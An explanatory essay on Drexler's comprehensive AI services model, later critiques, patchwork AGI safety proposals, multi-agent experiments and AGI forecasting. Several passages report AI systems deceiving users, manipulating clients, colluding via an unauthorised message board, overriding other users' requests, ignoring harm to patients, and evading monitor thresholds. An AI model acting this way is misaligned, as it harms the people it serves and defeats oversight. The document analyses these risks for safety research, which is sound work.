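An agent can also provide a service if its task has limits, and it can have a good deal of autonomy within those limits. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its own route and speed, but its job ends at the destination. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, which introduced many AI safety researchers to the model, counts any agent that works in limited episodes as a service.

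Drexler's main example is language translation. The task ends once the system has produced the translated text, but doing it well requires broad knowledge. A program cannot reliably translate a chemistry textbook without knowing some chemistry, or a novel without knowing how people behave. An ideal translator might know more about almost every subject than any human and still do nothing but translate. A safety plan can therefore restrict an AI to a narrow task without restricting what it knows.

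Google's translation systems were already moving in this direction. Drexler describes one network that translated between 12 language pairs but was no larger than a model built for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar representations in the network, which suggests that it represented meaning partly independently of language. The training examples and the measures of quality and efficiency defined the task well enough without a formal definition of translation.

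Like Minsky's chess machine, a translation system might seize more computers in order to translate better. Drexler gives two reasons why it need not. The first is that its goal covers only the sentence it is translating, so a plan that would only help next year is useless to it. He draws on Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant machine might have terrible goals, but it also implies that such a machine could have very modest ones.

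The other reason is that optimisation narrows a system. Optimising a car for racing makes it worse at carrying passengers. Drexler writes that the components of optimised systems would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". For example, developers who reward a translation system for quality and penalise it for wasted computing will tend to remove any planning that does not help it translate.

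Both reasons depend on what training produces. Developers may set a bounded task and still get a system with aims that extend beyond it, particularly if those aims require little computing and don't lower its test scores. Translation is also an unusually easy case, because a translated sentence rarely has much effect by itself, whereas somebody may carry out the plan that a planning service produces.

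### Learning and competence

The word "intelligence" covers both the ability to learn and the ability to perform. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, even if the expert has stopped learning. Drexler imagines a scientist who can no longer form long-term memories but could still solve problems brilliantly. Hendrycks and colleagues would give this scientist no marks for storing new information.

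AI developers routinely separate the two abilities, which usually go together in people. They train a system, then release copies that do not change until the next version. Learning can happen elsewhere, using data from all the copies. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, together they would collect more than 11 years of continuous driving experience every day, and developers could use a new version to pass on the lessons to every car at once.

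This separation matters for safety because developers can test a fixed system before they release it and expect the released copies to behave the same way. A system that keeps learning may change after the tests.

Shah thought that this did not answer the usual worry about agents trained by trial and error. Researchers mostly worry about systems that learn or plan *while in use*, and a system with fixed contents can still do so if it has an external memory. The scratchpads that Brockman praised as a substitute for long-term memory are such a memory. They make a model more useful over a long job, but its later behaviour may depend on notes that did not exist when its developers tested it.

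### Many services and one utility function

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Many people in AI safety concluded from this that very capable AI would behave like the agent in the classic picture, and that a group of capable systems would in effect merge into one such agent.

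Drexler thinks neither conclusion follows. The conditions can be trivial to meet. A system that makes only one choice cannot choose inconsistently, and a translation program can meet the conditions without having any preferences about the future of the world. A group of rational members is also not necessarily rational as a whole. Suppose three services review plans A, B and C for a client, and the client follows the majority.

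| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reviewer | A | B | C |
| Safety reviewer | B | C | A |
| Speed reviewer | C | A | B |

Each reviewer's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can describe the group's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

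The example shows only that a group need not act as one agent. A company still pursues profit even though its departments disagree. Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would tend to acquire resources and improve its technology, as today's economy does. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the biologist's word for a plant's growth towards light, and thinks it is a mistake to treat them as the will of a single being.

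For safety, it matters more whether the services would cooperate to deceive the people using them. Drexler argues that such deception would break down easily if many systems had different training, information and roles, and any one of them could expose the rest. If each of five critics has a 60 per cent chance of catching a deceptive answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵). If the critics are five copies of one program with the same blind spot, they will all miss it 40 per cent of the time. The variety of services therefore matters more than their number, and the CAIS model allows for variety but doesn't guarantee it.

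### Forecast and advice

Drexler presents CAIS as both a description of AI development and a recommendation. He describes developers building AI systems for particular tasks, combining them into larger systems, and automating more and more of their own work. He forecasts that this pattern can continue up to superintelligent levels of ability without any sudden break. He recommends that developers keep to it deliberately, give components bounded tasks, test them before release, and write guidelines that turn existing good practice into a norm. He expects little resistance, since the advice asks researchers to continue roughly as they are.

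The report does not always distinguish its forecast from its advice, though the two need different evidence. Several passages state that highly capable services "will (or readily could)" come before highly capable agents. If a company built a dangerous general agent first, that would refute "will" but not "readily could". The weaker claim is enough to justify the advice, because a safer route is worth recommending if it is available. It is much less reassuring about what will happen by default, since a developer who could take the safer route might still take another.

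### The value of AGI agents

The report's most controversial claim is that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Drexler means self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, and he expects agents with bounded jobs to be very useful. He argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single job like these requires every ability. Meeting demand for all such jobs requires a general ability to create new services, which the set of services already has. He concludes that an AGI agent would add nothing clients want and would be harder to build and test.

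Drexler applies this to a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. A superintelligent agent ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because its orders did not forbid it. But medical research is already divided among people who develop techniques, run experiments, model biological systems, allocate money and treat patients, with regulators overseeing them. Drexler expects AI to take over this work piece by piece. No machine would have curing cancer as its whole job, so nobody would have to define human welfare for one.

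Competition might still push people to hand control to agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, which are AI systems that only give information or advice. A tool has to wait for a person to act on its output, so a business that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to make.

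Drexler's services can act within their tasks as well as give advice, which answers part of this. Research services, for example, can choose experiments. He also concedes that speed favours AI control of "tactical" decisions, such as launching a defensive missile or trading shares, but not, in his view, of strategic ones. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for very fast responses. An AI system good enough to make excellent strategic decisions could instead suggest excellent options, and leaders would have every reason to keep the final choice.

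Tactics and strategy may not be separable, though. If a retailer's AI sets every price, order and work schedule hour by hour, the directors can still approve an annual plan, but most of what the company does will result from decisions they never saw.

For more technical reasons, Shah expected a single general agent to outperform the services at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He still agreed with Drexler that CAIS would come first, because structured systems tend to work sooner and with less computing power.

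Drexler answers that nobody would know how to train one undifferentiated system for conversation, driving and AI research, when researchers struggled to get a system to transfer what it learned even between similar video games. He also thinks separate components make systems more robust. Children chase balls into the road too rarely for a driving system to learn much about it from traffic, but they do it often in playgrounds, so the car would benefit from a component that has learned about people elsewhere. This example supports broad training at least as well as separate components, because one large network could learn from both roads and playgrounds. Large language models, which perform many tasks with a single network, later strengthened Shah's side of the argument.

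An agent that pursued money by any means might be worthless to society but still very attractive to its owner. Drexler recognises this danger and describes a system with full internet access and the sole objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that share prices will fall and then crash a power grid. His argument shows at most that people with ordinary needs have no compelling reason to build AGI agents, but some people have other needs.

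### Whether CAIS is a kind of AGI

Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. The complete set of services could do anything a general agent could, including offer users a single, seamless interface. It could even build a general agent. He is therefore arguing against AGI *agents*, and his subtitle describes the services "as General Intelligence".

Readers who used "AGI" as shorthand for the agent found this confusing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo published comments on the model in 2019, and in the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, treated AGI as something that approximates an expected utility maximiser. Ngo replied that an AGI might have this trait, but that the definition should not include it. He thought it was an open empirical question whether the first system able to do everything expected of an AGI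 would have the trait.

Shah pointed out that if AGI means something that can do all the tasks humans can do, CAIS is AGI. Another participant recalled Drexler saying in conversation that CAIS was a form of AGI, but not an agent-like one. Shah said he did not much care about the terminology as long as people were clear about which properties a system had. Together, the services would cover the full range of tasks expected of AGI, but they would not necessarily search through long-term plans for one that achieves an unlimited goal by deceiving or overpowering people.

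The answer depends on which definition of AGI a reader starts from.

| What AGI has to be | Does a complete set of services qualify? |
|---|---|
| AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks | Yes |
| A single *system* that does so, as in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft | Only if the whole set counts as one system |
| A versatile system with self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" (Goertzel and Pennachin) | Probably not |
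| An agent that maximises a utility function | No |

Ngo's approach seems better for studying the question. If the definition of AGI includes being a utility maximiser, Drexler's claim that general capability does not require one becomes the claim that AGI will not arrive, which he never made.

The term "superintelligence" causes a similar difficulty. Drexler calls a service "superintelligent-level" if it is extremely good at its own task. A superhuman translator would qualify, but it would fall far short of Bostrom's superintelligence, which must exceed people in virtually all domains. The complete set of services could meet Bostrom's definition if a collection counts as an intellect.

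### The risks Drexler granted

CAIS would make dangerous agents easier to build, since anyone could use the services to help design one. Drexler expects somebody to build one "unless actively prevented", because many people have long dreamed of AGI. He later stressed in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years* that he had meant to add to the concerns about agents, not dismiss them. If the services model is right, he wrote, superintelligent agents that threaten people could appear "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

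Agent-like behaviour might also appear without anyone intending it, much as unplanned evolution produced humans from far simpler creatures. Drexler admits that there is no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and that services that are safe on their own could interact in harmful ways. He expects developers to encounter small failures of this kind long before large ones and to learn from them, as aircraft designers learned from crashes of small aircraft. This expectation is reasonable for failures that developers notice.

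Other risks come from people. Criminals and hostile governments could use the services as easily as anyone else. Businesses and workers could lose out to applications built without bad intentions. Some services could harm their users while pleasing them, and Drexler thinks this may be among the hardest problems to solve, because the users would resist attempts to fix it. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible.

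The choice of objective makes a measurable difference when an AI gives advice. Suppose an AI adviser can recommend plan A, which is worth 10 to the client if adopted, or plan B, which is worth 8. The client has a 50 per cent chance of adopting A, but the adviser can present B persuasively enough to give it a 90 per cent chance of adoption. A plan that the client rejects is worth nothing.

| What developers train the adviser to maximise | Score for A | Score for B | Recommendation |
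|---|---|---|---|
| The expected result | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | B |
| The result *if the client adopts the plan* | 10 | 8 | A |

An adviser with the second objective gains nothing by manipulating the client, because its score does not depend on how likely the client is to accept its advice. Drexler recommends this objective but doubts the market will favour it. If companies compete for customers, the most appealing adviser may outsell the most honest one.

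### Which comes first

Drexler argues that if highly capable AI services exist before dangerous agents do, governments could use them to prepare. Teams of AI systems would invent attacks and defences in simulated contests, and the designers could give the defenders far more resources than any attacker would have. Governments would then deploy security services that watch for physical threats and block them. Against these defences, a superintelligent agent might be enormously capable by today's standards and still lack a decisive advantage. Drexler thinks this is more promising than building one agent to run the world according to human values, because nobody could define those values to general satisfaction and powerful governments would try to stop the project.

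Dai saw no reason to expect such a period of "unopposed preparation". In a comment on Shah's summary, he asked why someone would not assemble an AGI from services, or use services to design one, as soon as they could. Agents would then arrive at almost the same time as the services meant to contain them.

Shah suggested that Drexler would see little to gain from such an agent, since it would not be much more capable than the services it came from. Dai replied that ordinary police and armies using the same services could then deal with it, so the special defences that Drexler describes at length would be unnecessary. Shah also offered a reason to expect a delay, which was that methods at the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and it was unclear how to make one that plans over a very long period. Dai wondered why this problem should take longer to solve than the other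 obstacles to CAIS. Shah felt that it was more fundamentally difficult but could not fully explain why, and he agreed that the report's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

In the same exchange, Dai pointed out that a service can be dangerous even if its task is bounded. He imagined a planning service that is asked to cure cancer and has an hour, a fixed amount of computing and no goals beyond that hour. It could still produce a plan that kills everyone, and the plan could include deceiving people who might interfere. A person who reads the plan first can reject it, but somebody in a hurry might connect the service directly to machines that carry out its plans.

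Shah conceded that the service could write such a plan. The dangerous goals would then belong to the plan and not to the service that wrote it, and he thought this would make them easier to find and fix, though again he had trouble saying why. One reason might be that a written plan can be inspected, unlike the intentions hidden inside an agent. That helps only if a person or another service inspects the plan and can understand it. So limiting the planner's task protects people much less than limiting a translation service's task does, and most of the protection has to come from safeguards that apply before a plan is carried out.

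### If Drexler was right

Safety strategy would change in emphasis if general capability came from services.

| Problem | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Putting all human values into one agent's goals | Shrinks, because each service needs only goals that suit its task |
| Confining an AI that is far more capable than everything outside | Shrinks, because many systems of similar ability would exist elsewhere |
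| Choosing between fast research and human oversight | Shrinks for basic research, if people can supervise it from outside |
| Making agents safe | Remains, because people want agents and services would help to build them |
| Misuse, accidents and economic disruption | Remain, and probably arrive sooner |
| Harmful interactions among services | Grows, and needs methods for studying whole systems |
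| Preparing defences before dangerous agents appear | Becomes urgent |

Drexler wanted research on agents to continue, partly to find out which combinations of services might become agents, but he wanted more work on using AI to make other AI safer. His favourite example is a model that predicts what people would approve of. Developers could train it on news, fiction, law and advice columns, then use it to check other systems' plans. It would not need its own goals or a definition of what is truly good, because it would only have to flag plans that most people would find appalling. It could easily miss a plan whose harm comes from consequences nobody foresaw.

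The CAIS model also changes which signs forecasters would watch for. A government that expects one AGI might look for a single system that passes a broad test. Under the CAIS model, it should instead measure the share of AI research that AI already does, because that share would rise well before the services covered every task. OpenAI's figures on how often its systems finish research tasks are a measure of this kind, although those systems are agents.

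The order in which services arrive would also matter. Dai worried that a narrow problem solver might be enough to invent a dangerous technology, while a service that judges the technology's effects on society might need something close to general reasoning. Shah agreed that the services most important for safety could come late. If they do, a world of bounded services could be quite dangerous for years before anyone builds an AGI agent, and it would be hard to limit access to the simpler services that cause the harm. Funders would then have a reason to pay for protective services early, even where companies could earn more from building something else.

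## From separate services to networks of agents

Drexler published his report on comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in January 2019, and OpenAI released its paper on GPT-2 a month later. GPT-2's successors could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with a single network, whereas Drexler had expected separate systems to do these tasks. How much this weakens CAIS depends on whether the model describes how developers build AI or what they use it for.

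### One model under many services

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2023 that the report had overlooked foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs with a little extra training. Barnett read the report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job, and that automation would spread slowly from the cheapest jobs to the most expensive, though he allowed that Drexler may not have meant this. Training from scratch each time would be extremely wasteful once a good model took around 10²⁵ calculations to train.

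Barnett used invented prices to show the difference this makes. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one job from scratch. Automating ten jobs then costs $10 trillion, and companies will automate them one at a time, as each becomes worth the money. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each job costs $1 billion. Automating the first job still costs $1 trillion, but the next nine together cost only $9 billion. Little happens until somebody pays for the general model, and then automation spreads very quickly.

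The example exaggerates the jump, because generality comes in degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. Barnett guessed that training computation would have to grow by a factor of between 100,000 and 10 billion to get from a model that can automate a few valuable jobs to one that can automate almost all of them.

Only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, which Barnett thought might make AI development easier to control. But a flaw in one foundation model can turn up in every service that developers build on it.

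Shared flaws are a problem for Drexler's argument that varied services would expose one another's deceptions. Suppose that the five critics from the earlier example share a foundation model, and that a fifth of deceptive answers exploit a flaw all five critics inherited from it. Even if each critic catches 60 per cent of deceptive answers, about 20 per cent will get past all five, compared with about 1 per cent if the critics' mistakes were unrelated.

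Barnett still expected some specialisation, since large general models are expensive to run. A company that only needs translation will want a smaller, cheaper model, while an AI that runs a whole business may need to be as general as possible.

One reader of Barnett's post thought he had been too kind to Drexler. AI could have become modular, the reader wrote, but there were instead three big laboratories with three big models. The reader argued that every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, so if such a model ever tried to seize power, its copies would probably act together. Barnett replied that GPT-4 did not plot with its copies and was still a bounded service. He added that human assistants are versatile too, yet the economy divides up their work. Another reader recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole set of services on one floor of DeepMind's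 building, so CAIS may never have required many companies.

### Drexler's revisions

When Drexler revisited his report later in 2023, he wrote that language models had "diverged from anything I'd anticipated". He thought the report's abstract model still fitted reality quite well, because a general AI model can fill a narrow role, much as he had argued in 2019 about translation systems. So CAIS still describes the jobs people give to AI fairly well, but it describes how developers build AI much less well.

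He conceded more about agents. Language models had shown how one system could have very broad abilities, which he said undercut, "significantly (but not decisively)", his 2019 argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had believed. He also warned that a language model without goals of its own can play a character that has them, and may propose plans for world conquest if prompted.

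Drexler was reassured, however, that language models had learned a great deal about the world by reading, with little need to act in it by trial and error. He considered broad training through action more hazardous than training for particular tasks.

Drexler has since extended the model in his essay series *AI Prospects*. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he expects AGI to take the form of "an ecosystem in which generality itself is a specialized role". A large model would interpret the client's request, divide up the work and pass the parts to smaller models and other tools. One early example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

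The essay's economic argument starts from the cost of training, which is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Developers usually increase both together, so the cost grows with the square of the size. A model with 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) therefore costs about a hundredth as much to train as one with 500 billion. For the price of the large model, a developer could train a hundred of the smaller ones, with 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the large model.

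Ten times the parameters may not provide ten times the knowledge, though, because each of the hundred models has to learn grammar and common sense again. Specialised models also need experts to choose their training data and check their answers. Drexler grants that this need for human work made it easier for laboratories to train one model on everything, but he expects AI assistance to reduce it. He also warns that an orchestrating model could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own, so testing that model alone might reveal nothing alarming.

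By January 2026 Drexler had drawn the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which recommends organising AI as people organise large projects. Several systems propose plans, others criticise the plans, and people choose among them. Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors look for problems. Drexler points out that human organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understood everything involved. He argues that a group with this structure can be trustworthy even if some of its members are unreliable.

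Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the essay that month in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026). He credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services. He also describes going for a hike while several research agents worked, and returning to reports that would each have taken him perhaps a week. These agents chose their own steps, but each had a bounded job, so they were also services in Drexler's sense. The spread of AI agents since 2023 is therefore weak evidence against CAIS unless the agents also have open-ended goals.

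### Patchwork AGI

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the first AGI might be a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but reach general capability by combining complementary skills. They called this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. They criticized safety research for preparing mostly for a single system, and proposed a framework for "distributional AGI safety" that would cover groups of agents as well.

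Their example is a group of agents that together produce a financial analysis none of them could produce alone. One agent might find a company's filings, another extract the figures, a third write and run code to look for trends, and a fourth assign the work and assemble the report.

Such groups form only if connecting their members is cheap. Suppose a human analyst charges $500 for the report, and four agents charge $50 each. If a programmer has to connect the agents by hand for $400, the total is $600 and the client will keep the analyst. If the agents share a communication protocol that cuts this cost to $10, they can do the job for $210. In November 2024, Anthropic published one such standard, the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside data and tools.

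A network could therefore become more capable without any improvement in its models, because connecting them became cheaper. Most tests for AGI examine only single systems, so laboratories that rely on such tests alone could miss the change.

The framework has four layers of protection. The outermost is regulation, including insurance and legal liability for groups of agents, much as the law holds a company liable for what its employees do together. Before joining the network, each agent would also have to meet minimum standards, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for people to stop it.

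Rules for the market in which agents trade come between these layers. Every agent would have an identity that nobody could forge, tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay for the trouble they cause others. For example, an agent that tried to add data to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95 per cent of the data was redundant, because the clutter makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity rose suddenly.

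The remaining layer is monitoring, in which overseers would map which agents work together and look for clusters whose joint ability suddenly increases, especially if they are also gathering resources. They would keep their exact warning thresholds secret, since an agent that knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

These safeguards have drawbacks. The market has to affect the outside world to be useful, but every connection that lets it do so can also let it cause harm. Agents may trade too fast for people to check their decisions. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones unless clients pay extra for certified safety. Whoever controls the market's central systems would have great power, and a company or even the patchwork AGI itself might seize that control. The researchers acknowledge that many of the measures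 still need to be developed.

The hypothesis resembles CAIS in structure but differs in its view of the danger.

| | CAIS | Patchwork AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Where general capability lies | In the whole set of services | In the whole network of agents |
| How the parts come together | Developers and clients combine them for particular purposes | Agents trade with one another, perhaps without anyone planning the result |
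| Main danger | People misuse the services or build a dangerous agent with them | The network itself gains dangerous abilities or too much power |
| Main protection | Bounded tasks, competing critics and human choice among plans | Rules and monitoring for the network as a whole |

The two views differ partly in emphasis. Drexler accepted in 2019 that safe services could interact harmfully, and the DeepMind researchers think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe agents' interactions more easily than they can inspect a single model's internal reasoning. But Drexler presents a well-organised group of AI systems as an alternative to a dangerous AGI, while under the patchwork hypothesis the group could itself be the dangerous AGI. His safeguards also assume that somebody designs the group and assigns some members to criticise the others. In an open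 market of agents, there might be nobody responsible for doing so.

### Teams with a shared goal

Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested whether groups of agents behave as well as single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to one agent and to a team with a manager and eight programmers. The agents in a team all ran on the same Claude model, and none had a hostile role.

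In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which in this exercise was fatal if missed. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed treatment for only 14 people, half the number with sepsis, so the agents had to choose between meeting the safety target and staying within the cost limit.

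The teams chose safety less often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to others. Each programmer wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When an agent did notice that patients would be harmed, it more often ignored the problem, excused it or left it to another agent.

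To estimate how much this mattered, they compared runs statistically. Across all the models, a single agent's safety score was about 24 points higher than a team's. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84 per cent of the gap. That figure may be somewhat too high, because another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether each behaviour had occurred, and it had access to the run's outcome. However, its instructions required it to quote evidence for each behaviour it recorded.

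Results were weaker on a second job, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap. So more capable models do not reliably make worse teams, but a good result on one job does not guarantee one on another.

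The attempts to repair the teams bear most directly on Drexler's advice. Group chats did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it.

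This weakens Drexler's case for bounded tasks, which he valued because they give an AI no reason to seize resources. The programmers in these teams stayed within their jobs, which was a large part of the problem because nobody's job included the safety of the whole. The review results also count against relying on critics, but less strongly, because the reviewers ran on the same model as the agents they reviewed. Drexler wants critics that differ from one another and compete to find faults. The safety lead improved the team's decisions without any change to the model, which supports his view that organisation matters.

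### Agents that work for different people

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and compete for a shared resource. This is closer to the market that the patchwork hypothesis describes than a team in an office, whose members share an employer. The researchers ran 77 scenarios in four settings, usually 20 times each, and compared one agent acting for everybody with a team of agents, one for each person, that could exchange messages.

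The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings. For the computing budget and the software release, the figures are shares of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got another one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
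|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario one person made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

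The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, teams often failed despite having the information they needed. When patients' details were spread over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80 per cent of the cases where the team failed to get the patient the appointment. Among the personal assistants, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message.

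Agents also interfered with one another. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, though Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so rewarding agents for the group's total success would have rewarded the interference.

These results count against the prediction that copies of one model would act as a unit. Among the personal assistants, at least one Opus 5 agent overrode another user's request in 72 per cent of team runs, for example by removing an item someone had asked for. Instructions from different users were enough to bring the copies into conflict. But the prediction was about a power-seeking model, whose copies might cooperate better than copies that work for different people.

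The experiment supports the idea of one all-purpose AGI agent less than its headline result might suggest. The single agent had a bounded job, such as managing one clinic's calendar for a morning, so Drexler could call it a coordinating service. Teams also outperformed the single agent under some designs. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on what they heard and to finish each booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's. Teams of four or eight researchers also did better than the single agent when they were given a lead agent told to put the most valuable work first.

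A company can add a lead to its own team, but strangers' agents that meet on a booking site have no common employer to appoint one. The clinic instructions also came from researchers who already knew how the teams had failed. The experiments therefore support the DeepMind researchers' case for rules that cover a whole network, although they did not test those researchers' proposals. In one of the more successful remedies, Paliskara and colleagues used a rule of this kind, which blocked each personal assistant from placing an order until it had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases, the assistants honoured the request in 73 per cent of them with the rule, compared with 45.5 per cent without it.

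### Collusion

The failures in these experiments mostly came from too little cooperation, but agents can also cooperate when they should not. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

Drexler's claim that designers can prevent collusion depends on conditions that a shared message board removes. He wanted critics to be varied and to have no memory of earlier dealings with one another, but agents that share a board can pool what they know and pick up where others left off. The incident weakens the stronger claim in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that practical designs "naturally" work against collusion, though it does not show that collusion is unavoidable in a system that meets Drexler's conditions. Developers may have to enforce the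 separation between agents and keep checking that it holds.

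## Forecasts that change with the definition

If a network of agents can have general capability, anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide whether such a network would count. A single forecast date depends on many choices of this kind. The report on AGI forecasting by Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, is a useful example because it sorts the definitions carefully and yet sometimes mixes them up.

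### Eight definitions and three stages

Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts and list eight of them.

| Name in RAND's report | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Most economically valuable work, at human level or above |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best professionals |
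| Cognitive capability equivalence | Match a well-educated adult in every main cognitive ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues require |
| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Form and pursue complex goals in many fields without instructions on method |
| Recursive self-improvement | All or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Scientific research automation | Original research at expert level, from hypothesis to experiment |
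| Transformative AI | Cause very large economic or social changes |

They mostly use the first, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. AI could meet these definitions years apart. For example, a system that ran an AI laboratory on its own but knew no law or accounting would meet the definition based on recursive self-improvement well before it could do most of the world's paid work.

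Only the last definition concerns effects on society, while the other seven concern ability. To keep the two apart, the report divides the arrival of advanced AI into three stages:

- *Capability existence*, when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- *Operational deployment*, when widely used products and workflows include the ability.
- *Onset of societal transformation*, when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a significant scale.

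Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2030 that can do any office job. Insurers and hospitals then spend several years on contracts, security checks and liability questions before they use it widely, and several more reorganising their work around it. A clear change first appears in national employment figures in 2045. A 15-year gap would be short by historical standards, since American manufacturing as a whole gained productivity from electricity only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

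AI may spread faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that very capable systems might help remove the obstacles to their own use. Anyone who expects this cannot accept both forecasts, and the researcher and the economist then have a real disagreement about what will happen.

A government also needs to know which stage a forecast refers to before acting on it. A dangerous ability can do harm before anyone sells it, so safety and security measures have to be timed to the first stage. Labour and education policy can respond to changes in the economy, so governments have more time to observe and adjust.

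### The survey of 2023

The most quoted dates for HLMI come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of the people they contacted. In 2022 they had put very similar questions to 738 researchers from two of the same conferences.

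One question, which 1,714 people answered in 2023, was about HLMI, defined in the survey as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other question, which 774 people answered, was about the full automation of labor, when machines could be built to carry out any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the survey asked respondents to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

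Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent, alongside results from a similar survey in 2016.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

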